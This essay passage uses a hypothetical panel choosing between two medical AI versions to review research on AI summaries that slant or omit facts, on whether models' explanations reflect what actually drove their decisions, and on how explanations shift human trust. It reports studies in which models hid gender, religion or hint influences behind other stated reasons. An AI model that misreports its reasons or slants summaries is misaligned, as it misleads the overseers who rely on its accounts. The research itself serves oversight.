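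*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of each summary with that of its source. A model classified both as positive, neutral or negative, and the two differed in an average of 21.86 percent of cases across 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 product reviews and four fairly small models. Nearly all of the changes were to or from neutral rather than outright reversals, and in the reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, which covers later results from the research, reports about 26 percent and a shift toward the positive, so the direction seems to depend on the models and texts.

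Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favored the start of a text, and found that in 5.94 percent of cases the summary was noticeably closer to the first third of its source than to the middle. This can matter a great deal for a single document, such as a Samsung tablet review described by ScienceBlog. The review opens with enthusiasm, then criticizes the small storage, bad connection and weak battery, and ends with the reviewer returning the tablet.

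The 2025 results depend on the assumption that a change of tone affects readers. The team later tested this on buyers, and Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading human-written text. This finding fits the assumption but doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because an AI summary can also be shorter or easier to follow. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) comes closer to isolating it, since it used summaries that stressed either a topic's benefits or its harms and measured people's attitudes, intentions and policy views. Few readers are likely to correct a slant by checking the source. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

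### Three accurate versions of the medical page

The panel's page could describe the difference in harms in any of these ways, and all of them are true:

- Version A completed 99.94 percent of conversations without serious harm, and version B completed 99.98 percent.
- Version A contributed to three times as many serious harms as version B.
- Compared with version B, version A contributed to one extra serious harm for every 375 extra questions it answered.

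We can only guess how a real panel would respond, but the classic experiments suggest which way each sentence would sway it. The percentages show how often no harm occurs and look almost identical, which should help A. "Three times as many" should help B. The third sentence gives the break-even rate and is the only one that mentions the benefit that comes with the extra harms.

The sentences also differ in how much a reader can work out from them. Readers who know there were 10,000 conversations can convert the percentages back into counts of six harms and two. They can't do this with "three times as many", which would also be true of three harms and one, or of 6,000 and 2,000. The break-even sentence has the same weakness, since it would also be true of 400 extra harms and 150,000 extra answers. The choice of words is therefore partly an omission, and printing the four original counts would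 repair it.

Even the threefold difference depends on the choice to compare harms per conversation. Version B answered fewer questions, so it had fewer chances to do damage. Per answered question, version A's rate is about two and a half times version B's. A writer who wanted to alarm the panel could instead point out that, over a million conversations, version A would contribute to 400 more serious harms than version B.

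Suppose that all four of A's extra harms happened to teenagers, and that the page leaves this out. All three sentences are still accurate, and rewording them cannot supply the missing fact. A panel member who thinks a serious harm matters as much as 300 answers would choose A. If she considers harm to a teenager twice as bad, the four extra harms count for 600 answers each, and she should choose B.

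Omitting this fact also hides a better option. The developer could give version A to adults and version B to teenagers. If teenagers ask 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, and each version answers the same share of questions from teenagers as from adults, the combination answers 9,350 questions and contributes to two serious harms. That is 150 fewer answers and four fewer serious harms than with A alone, or fewer than 40 answers lost per harm avoided. Members who disagreed fiercely about losing 375 answers per harm avoided might all accept that. The omission made their value conflict look harder than it was.

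### Is any wording neutral?

Describing each outcome both ways, as in "6 people came to serious harm and 9,994 did not", removes the imbalance that Tversky and Kahneman studied. The writer still has to decide which number comes first and whether to count per conversation or per answer. The writer also has to choose whether to say version B "declined", "refused" or "failed to answer" 2,000 questions, and these verbs imply different amounts of blame for the same event.

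Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, question whether such choices should be neutral. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener can learn something about the glass's history from the wording, even though both phrases describe the same amount of water. If speakers choose their words for reasons, a listener who responds to the words is not necessarily making a mistake. Likewise, a doctor who says that 10 in 100 patients die may be hinting that this is a lot for such an operation.

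This is a good reply to the claim that framing effects prove people irrational. It helps the medical panel less, because the inference works only if the writer had a reason that the reader can guess. When a safety engineer writes "three times as many serious harms," her colleagues can assume she finds the difference worrying. An AI may write the same phrase because its instructions contained it, because similar reports usually use it, or because it favors version B. In the last case, the wording reflects the AI's preference, and the panel would absorb a recommendation that nobody had openly made.

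AI models may also pass on wording that they should have ignored. When Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models their choices without any cards, all six chose the safe option less often when the text described losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. With four cards, the gap fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than with none. These are older models, and they were choosing rather than summarizing. Still, if a developer's internal notes describe version A in terms of the harms it caused, a model this sensitive to wording could easily carry that slant into its summary.

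Rewording can change the facts as well as the emphasis, even when the writer tries to avoid it. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote decision problems to stress different values while trying to keep the facts the same. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate." A reader could fairly object that the new version leaves out the harm, so "harmful" raises the same problem here as "serious harms" did for counting.

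A perfectly neutral page is probably impossible, but some pages are clearly less slanted than others. If a page gives all the counts, with the same denominator for both versions, readers can work out the other descriptions themselves, which they can't do from "three times as many" alone.

### Measuring omission and wording effects

In the simplest test for omissions, people who have studied the source but not the summary list the facts a good summary must contain. Checkers then count how many are missing. *Remembered as Brief* used two AI judges and counted an item as missing only when both agreed. Another method is to quiz readers. In *ViSIL* (2026), 37 participants answered questions about videos they had watched in full or knew only from a summary, which was text alone or text with one or three images. The difference in accuracy shows how much the summary lost.

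Both tests count lost facts, and most lost facts would not change anyone's mind. To find out whether an omission matters for a value judgment, the developer can give some readers the page and others the same page with one fact added:

omission effect = share choosing A from the page alone − share choosing A with the fact added.

If 60 percent of readers chose A from the page alone and 35 percent chose it after learning about the teenagers, the omission would have raised support for A by 25 points. Researchers can analyze readers with different values separately, since a fact that decides the matter for one reader may be irrelevant to another.

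Somebody must first discover the omitted fact, and a random sample is a poor way to find rare harms. Reading 200 random conversations out of the 10,000 takes ten hours and has only an 11 percent chance of finding any of version A's six harms. Reading the eight conversations that the AI counted as harmful takes 24 minutes and would probably reveal that four of the patients were teenagers. It would miss any harms that the AI failed to count, so the developer needs to look for those another way, such as by following up with patients.

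The effect of wording is usually measured as the share of readers who choose A under one wording minus the share who choose it under another. Chandramouli and Gernand call a wording harmless only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for this gap lies within 10 percentage points of zero. Detecting a true 10-point gap four times out of five requires roughly 390 readers per wording when opinion is evenly split. A panel of ten can't test its own page this way, so the developer would have to recruit other readers beforehand. Each reader should see only one wording, because people who see both may notice the difference and make their answers match.

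Even when the gap is zero, the wording may have changed many verdicts by pushing as many readers toward A as toward B. To detect this, researchers can ask the same people twice, with a delay, and count how many change their verdict. Some would change it anyway, so the test needs a baseline. Hwang and colleagues supplied one for three small AI models by adding paraphrases that changed the words but not the emphasis. Wording that stressed a particular value changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, but the paraphrases alone changed 18 to 22 percent, so about half of the apparent effect was ordinary instability. More vivid wording changed 9 to 17 percent, no more than the paraphrases written for comparison with it.

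AI models' reactions to a page seem to be a poor guide to a panel's, although models would be much cheaper test readers than people. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, the models showed gaps of 27 to 79 points without any cards, while the students who had read little or nothing extra showed a gap of 19 points. The two groups did not get identical tests, but the difference is large.

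## Does the explanation report what moved the AI's recommendation?

Suppose the panel's page has complete facts and balanced wording, and ends, "I recommend version B because serious harm cannot be undone." The AI might actually have favored B because the developer's notes praised it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the AI's answer. An explanation can be sensible and well written without being faithful.

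### Testing a stated reason

Most tests of faithfulness involve changing the input and seeing how the output changes. If the AI recommends B because serious harm can't be undone, it should recommend B less often when the harms can be undone. The developer can edit the records so that all eight patients recover fully, change nothing else and ask again. If the AI recommends B as often as before, the permanence of the harm didn't affect its recommendation.

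Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, ran a test like this on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They asked it to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials and cited skills, character and age in its explanations. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender in either version.

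Explanations can also name factors that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that covers both errors, requiring an explanation to mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. In the paper's example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and concludes that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The model's explanation should mention the secrecy if it now concludes that Jordan wanted to take credit, and leave it out if its conclusion stays the same. An AI that listed every fact it had read as a reason would fail this test, even though it would never omit a real cause.

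The test can miss a cause when two causes support the same recommendation. Suppose the harm figures and the developer's notes both favor version B, and either alone would be enough to make the AI recommend it. Removing the notes doesn't change the recommendation, and neither does making the harms equal, so it looks as if neither mattered. The developer would have to change both at once to see their effect.

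*From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, raises two further problems. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and asking it to explain itself can change its answer. Asking each question many times deals with the first problem, and Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question in their main experiments. The second matters less for the panel, which sees only recommendations that came with an explanation, as long as the developer also asks for explanations when testing the AI.

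### When the AI's reasons matter

If panel members have checked the counts and weigh the options themselves, it hardly matters what moved the AI. A member who thinks one serious harm is as bad as 500 unanswered questions should choose B even if the AI recommended B for a silly reason. She can judge the argument "serious harm cannot be undone" on its merits, as she would if she read it in an unsigned letter.

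The AI's reasons matter more if she gives its recommendation some weight of its own, as people readily do. She might think the AI has read all 10,000 conversations and she hasn't, so she can learn something about them from its preference for B. That's reasonable if the preference came from something in the conversations. If it came from the developer's notes, she has learned only what was in the notes.

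Explanations that misreport what moved the recommendation matter most when people are judging the AI's own values. The developer may want to know whether the AI could choose between future versions without a panel, and would then use its stated reason to predict what it will do in other cases. An AI that claims to put avoiding permanent harm first but actually follows the notes will look trustworthy until the notes change.

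### Early findings

Turpin and colleagues published one of the first studies of the problem in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing. Models cited this evidence to justify choices that a social bias had influenced, and their explanations hid the bias.

Matton and colleagues reused these questions and found that explanations could also hide the effect of safety measures. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they couldn't tell, because the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models frequently picked the man who had asked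 for help, so ambiguity alone had not stopped them from choosing. The mention of wealth had made them cautious. Many people would approve of that caution, but the models' explanations almost never cited wealth as a reason for it.

A medical exam question in the same study is closer to the panel's situation. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to choose a long-term treatment. Its explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected the model's answers more than three times as much as either of these, but no explanation mentioned it.

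Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The study found that models failed to mention hints that had decided their answers, according to Li, Guo and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026).

Tests that plant hints now reveal less, because newer models seldom follow the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests stop working as models improve, whether or not the explanations have become more faithful. A model that ignores a crude hint may still be influenced by something subtler and not mention it.

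### Results from newer models

Mayne and colleagues therefore asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the AI will do next. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees that answer, along with a similar patient who differs in one or two details, and predicts what the first model will conclude about the new patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

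score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the second model is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11 and 36.5 percent. So their explanations contained information about how they decide, but most of the errors remained. Some errors were unavoidable because the models were inconsistent. Even a perfect predictor would have scored only 78 percent on Qwen3-32B.

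Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But the replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so another capable model could have supplied most of the useful reasoning.

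Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. That principle can't explain both choices, but a preference for sparing women can. Each model answered each question only once, so any single pair of answers could be due to chance. But across all seven tasks, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The panel's problem looks more like the car dilemma than like predicting diabetes, which is a reason to be wary of the AI's stated principles.

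*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, another 2026 study, supports the same conclusion. It found that models' moral explanations had nearly identical profiles across six quite different dilemmas. We would expect this if models had a standard way of writing about ethics whatever the case, but the evidence is weaker because the same principles might really apply to all six.

A factor the AI doesn't mention can change how it weighs a fact it does mention. In Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues' *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion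 in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. An AI could similarly describe 1,500 lost answers as a minor drawback when it favors version B, and as 1,500 people turned away when it favors A.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans or university admissions. In all seven, they found effects of a few percentage points from factors such as gender, ethnicity and formal writing. Nobody could spot effects that small by reading explanations one at a time. The researchers found them by having an AI propose factors that might matter, then varying each one across many applications. This method misses any factor that the AI doesn't propose.

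### Comparing stated weights with actual weights

The panel would also like to know how much weight the AI gives to each value. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report this. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

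The models then made new choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The method finds the weights that best account for a set of choices. In an invented example, the AI that wrote the panel's page compares four pairs of medical assistants, 100 times each:

| Extra answers from the first assistant | Extra serious harms from the first assistant | How often the AI recommends the first assistant |
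|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | −4 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 50% |

Let x be the extra answers in thousands and z the extra harms. The regression assumes that the probability of recommending the first assistant is

1 / (1 + e^−(ax − hz)),

and looks for the weights a and h that fit best. In the first row there are no extra harms, and a probability of 73 percent requires ax to be about 1, so a is 1. In the second row, 88 percent requires 4h to be about 2, so h is 0.5. These weights also give the right percentages for the other two rows. One harm therefore counts as much as 0.5 thousand answers, which means that the AI recommends as if its break-even rate were 500 answers per harm. The last row shows this directly, since 2,000 extra answers exactly balance four extra harms.

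Suppose the AI claims that it treats one harm as equal to 1,000 answers. If a is still 1, it should have recommended the first assistant in the last row only 12 percent of the time, so the claim is wrong by a factor of two. Real data are messier than this table. Plunkett and colleagues asked for each choice once and varied the options, so they had to use a computer to find the weights that best fit all the choices. They also divided each difference by the attribute's range to make the weights comparable.

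They then asked the models to rate how heavily they had weighted each attribute, and compared the ratings with the estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. For the randomly generated preferences, the correlation was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without training in these preferences, the models could not guess the weights, and the correlations were .10 and −.01.

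Next, the researchers trained the models on examples of correct self-reports and tested them on characters that the examples hadn't covered. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not given them, such as their existing ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. For these preferences, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

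These results are encouraging, but a correlation of .71 leaves large errors in individual cases. If the weights and the reports both follow bell curves, a report this accurate still puts two randomly chosen attributes in the wrong order about one time in four. A correlation can also be perfect while the exchange rate is wrong. If an AI's weights are 10 for answers and 40 for harms, and it adds 20 to every weight it reports, the correlation is still perfect, but harms appear to count twice as much as answers instead of four times as much.

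The models also had to rate only five attributes, all listed by the researchers. In the panel's case, the factor that mattered most might be the developer's notes, which nobody would put on a list of attributes. The models were choosing for fictional characters, too. A model may find it easier to report what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal than to report how it weighs a patient's injury, especially if its training rewards it for sounding ethical.

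In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but they question whether the models observe themselves deciding. Training could have stored a fact about a model's preferences that the model later looks up, much as a man may know he is a cautious driver without having noticed why he braked just now. An accurate stored fact would be useful to the panel, but it would describe the AI's general habits, not what produced this recommendation.

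Singh and colleagues also note that anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights without asking it. The developer can do that, and the estimate would be better evidence than the AI's own report. The panel could then read on the page that, in tests, the AI recommended as if one serious harm mattered as much as 500 answers. A member whose rate is 300 would know that the AI's recommendation of B reflects a value she doesn't share.

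### Training models to explain themselves

Like Plunkett and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that training improves self-reports. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and what the new answer would be. Before training, the copy got both parts right 8.9 percent of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. After training, it got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time. A different model with the same training reached 58.1 percent, so an explainer seems to do better when it resembles the model it explains.

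A model that can detect an influence on its decision may not disclose it. Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became good at this, but their explanations still tended to omit the words that had changed their decisions. The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning a factor when it had changed the decision and leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as .66.

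The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less well to new kinds of influence. One model that learned to disclose the effect of random words also became somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion. The other model did not, and training on users' opinions didn't help either model with random words. A developer who has trained an AI to disclose the influence of a hint therefore can't assume that it will disclose the influence of the notes. Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanations could lead overseers to rely on them too much, and they want people to check the explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

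### True reasons and good reasons

A faithful explanation can report a recommendation that rests on bad values. Suppose the page reads, "I recommend version A because more answers will bring the developer more subscribers." If that is what moved the AI, the explanation is faithful, but the panel should give the recommendation no weight. Faithfulness is valuable here because it lets the panel see the problem.

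An unfaithful explanation can still be informative. The permanence of serious harm is worth considering even if it played no part in the AI's recommendation. The panel can check the eight records to see which patients recovered. If most of version A's harms were temporary, "serious harm cannot be undone" is a poor argument for B, even if the AI's explanation accurately reports what moved its recommendation.

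## Do explanations raise confidence more than accuracy?

A useful explanation should leave people confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. Researchers can test this by asking questions with known answers and comparing people's confidence with their accuracy.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose a panel member reads 100 factual claims on AI-written pages and judges whether each is true. She is 90 percent sure of 60 of her verdicts and 60 percent sure of the other 40. The developer then checks the transcripts and finds that she was right about 42 of the 60 (70 percent) and 24 of the 40 (60 percent). She was well calibrated when she was 60 percent sure, but 20 points too confident when she was 90 percent sure.

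A common way to combine such groups into one number is

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where N is the total number of judgments and nₘ is the number in group m. Her error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that she can tell true claims from false ones. She was right 66 percent of the time overall, so if she had said "66 percent" every time, her calibration error would have been zero, but her confidence wouldn't have helped anyone choose which verdicts to recheck. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Counting ties as half, she scores about 55 percent, so her confidence is little help in finding the wrong verdicts.

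### Confidence in wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI.

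The third experiment measured confidence as well as correctness. Half of its 812 participants could consult the AI. In a separate split, half earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Condition | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI available, no payment | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
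| No AI, payment for accuracy | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

Without AI or payment, average confidence was close to the share of correct answers. With AI, confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 66 points. People who declined to answer presumably reported low confidence, so part of the increase could reflect fewer people declining. But that can't explain most of it, because even if everyone who declined reported zero, the people who answered without AI would have averaged only about 36.

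People who could consult the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

Payment raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 percent among people who could use the AI, probably because they asked for advice less often (on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44). It barely changed their confidence or their willingness to decline. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payment before every question. People with AI then declined 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without payment, but people with the same reminders and no AI declined 41 percent of the time. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

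Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the advice would be wrong. They asked about details too minor to appear in much online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made something up. Three newer models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how well they do with AI in ordinary use. If someone has learned from experience that an AI is right three times in four, 76 percent confidence in its answer is reasonable. The researchers don't know whether the drop in people declining to answer would be as large if the advice were usually right.

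Another limitation of the medical panel results is that they mainly show the effect of having an answer, because the researchers had told the AI to answer briefly. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give everyone the AI's answer and only some people the explanation.

### What an explanation adds to an answer

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people. Participants read a short profile and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

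The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. People who read neutral explanations followed it more often than people who saw only the prediction. Mildly persuasive explanations seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

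In a hypothetical example, a reader sees 100 AI predictions, of which 70 are right. Each question has only two possible answers, so she is right whenever she follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, she follows 56 of the right predictions and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so she gets 71 answers right. With explanations, she follows 59 of the right predictions but rejects only 12 of the wrong ones, so she still gets 71 right. Her agreement with the AI rises from 71 predictions to 77, but she gains three right answers and loses three.

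Marusich and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with explanations raising reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding should be tested again. About 23 percent of people who read persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30 percent of those who saw only predictions, but that difference could be due to chance.

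The participants learned after every answer whether it was right, which may be why they did not become overconfident. The medical panel never gets such feedback, so its members could become overconfident.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found no effect on confidence. People rated their confidence in their decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.78 with no explanation, 5.78 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict. So explanations can increase reliance without making people more confident.

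### Longer explanations

Length, however, does seem to raise confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people AI answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the AI's accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was about 60 percent, not much better than guessing.

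The models' internal probabilities were more informative than the explanations were to people. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and researchers can read these probabilities directly. They had a discrimination score of 75 to 78 percent. An explanation could therefore sound equally convincing whether the model gave the answer a high or low probability.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest contained no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. But their discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the single sentence, so the extra reasoning did not help them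 spot wrong answers.

The stated certainty also had a strong effect, which a developer can use. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the AI's. When they overrode it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time. Similarly, a page that includes the sentence "I may have missed some harms" gives the panel a reason to investigate, but the panel still has to find the missing harms.

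These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all several generations old. Newer models may express uncertainty better, but Steyvers and colleagues suggest one cause that could still apply to them. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may teach models to make them more convincing than they should be. If so, the panel's ratings could make future pages more persuasive without making them more accurate.

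Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human raters in all five experiments in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They report that written explanations of energy forecasts raised the models' confidence without improving accuracy, and they attribute this to the presence of extra text, regardless of its content. These results are not evidence about human confidence, but the same comparison would be worth trying with people.

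### Explanations that expose mistakes

In other experiments, explanations helped. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

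Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Following a colored line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly quick, even in a maze that size, which is slow to solve.

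The researchers also wrote the same route out as directions, such as "left, up, right, up," which people could check only by tracing every step themselves. Overreliance was no lower than when people saw only the suggested exit. Comparing the directions with the highlighting is especially useful because both exposed the same mistakes, but the mistakes took more work to find in the directions.

In the easiest version to check, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

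Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This would explain many of the earlier failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. Studying the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, which may be why people often accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

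The maze studies did not measure whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. A small user study by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, found that an AI's step-by-step reasoning raised both. Twenty volunteers used a diagram of who trusted whom in an online network to work out how much one member would trust another. Each of the 12 questions appeared twice, once with the AI's reasoning and once without. The reasoning raised accuracy by about 29 percent and confidence by about 25 percent.

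The researchers hid the AI's final answer, so participants had to use its reasoning to reach their own. That may have made a large difference. But 20 people is a small sample, and seeing each question twice could have affected the answers. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not confident at all" to "very confident", which doesn't translate into percentages. So we know that confidence and accuracy both went up, but we can't tell whether they matched.

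Explanations also improved accuracy on harder reasoning in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI's answer and its explanation were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only the answer. Those who saw the explanation followed 89.2 percent of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5 percent of its wrong ones, the highest rates for any kind of help in the experiment.

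These figures imply that the AI was right about 60 percent of the time, so people with explanations did better than they would have by always following it, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes. The result also complicates the conclusion from the maze study, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had given LSAT explanations as an example of ones that may be too complicated to help. The newer explanations may have been easier to follow, or a difficult explanation may help a reader who is willing to work through it.

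### When checking is cheap

These results differ more by how easy the explanation is to check than by how well it is written. A colored line through a wall is obviously wrong. An LSAT question comes with all the text needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of when people working with an AI changed their answers, supports this. It found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12 percent.

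The explanation for a prediction that a student will probably pass might be that he studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class. The reader can confirm both facts in the student's profile, but they don't establish that he will pass, and the explanation for a wrong prediction can be just as accurate. People answering the film questions had no film to check, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for an answer elsewhere.

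Cheap checking is therefore useful only if it can reveal the kind of mistake that matters. For the medical page, the cost and value of checking vary from sentence to sentence:

- "Version A contributed to these six serious harms," with links to the conversations, takes about 18 minutes to check. The panel can see whether each harm happened and how serious it was.
- "Version A contributed to no other serious harms" takes up to 500 hours to check.
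- "Version B declined most questions about drug doses" is easy to check if the page links to a list of those questions, though somebody must also make sure the list is complete.
- "Version B is the more responsible choice" can't be checked in this way, because no conversation could show that it is wrong.

A panel that checks the six linked conversations and finds them all accurate may feel that it has verified the whole page, but it has no better evidence than before that the list of harms is complete. The page should list which claims the links support and which would need a wider search to verify.

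The maze studies also suggest that a panel will check more if a mistake has consequences for its members. Payment can create those consequences, and telling the panel that patients will start using its chosen version the next day might too, though none of these studies tested that.

### Confidence about a value tradeoff

Finally, the panel must decide whether avoiding one serious harm is worth giving up 375 answers. Suppose the member from the calibration example says she is 90 percent sure that version B is better. The developer can't calculate her calibration error without knowing how often her choices of this kind are right, and there is no list of correct value judgments to compare them with.

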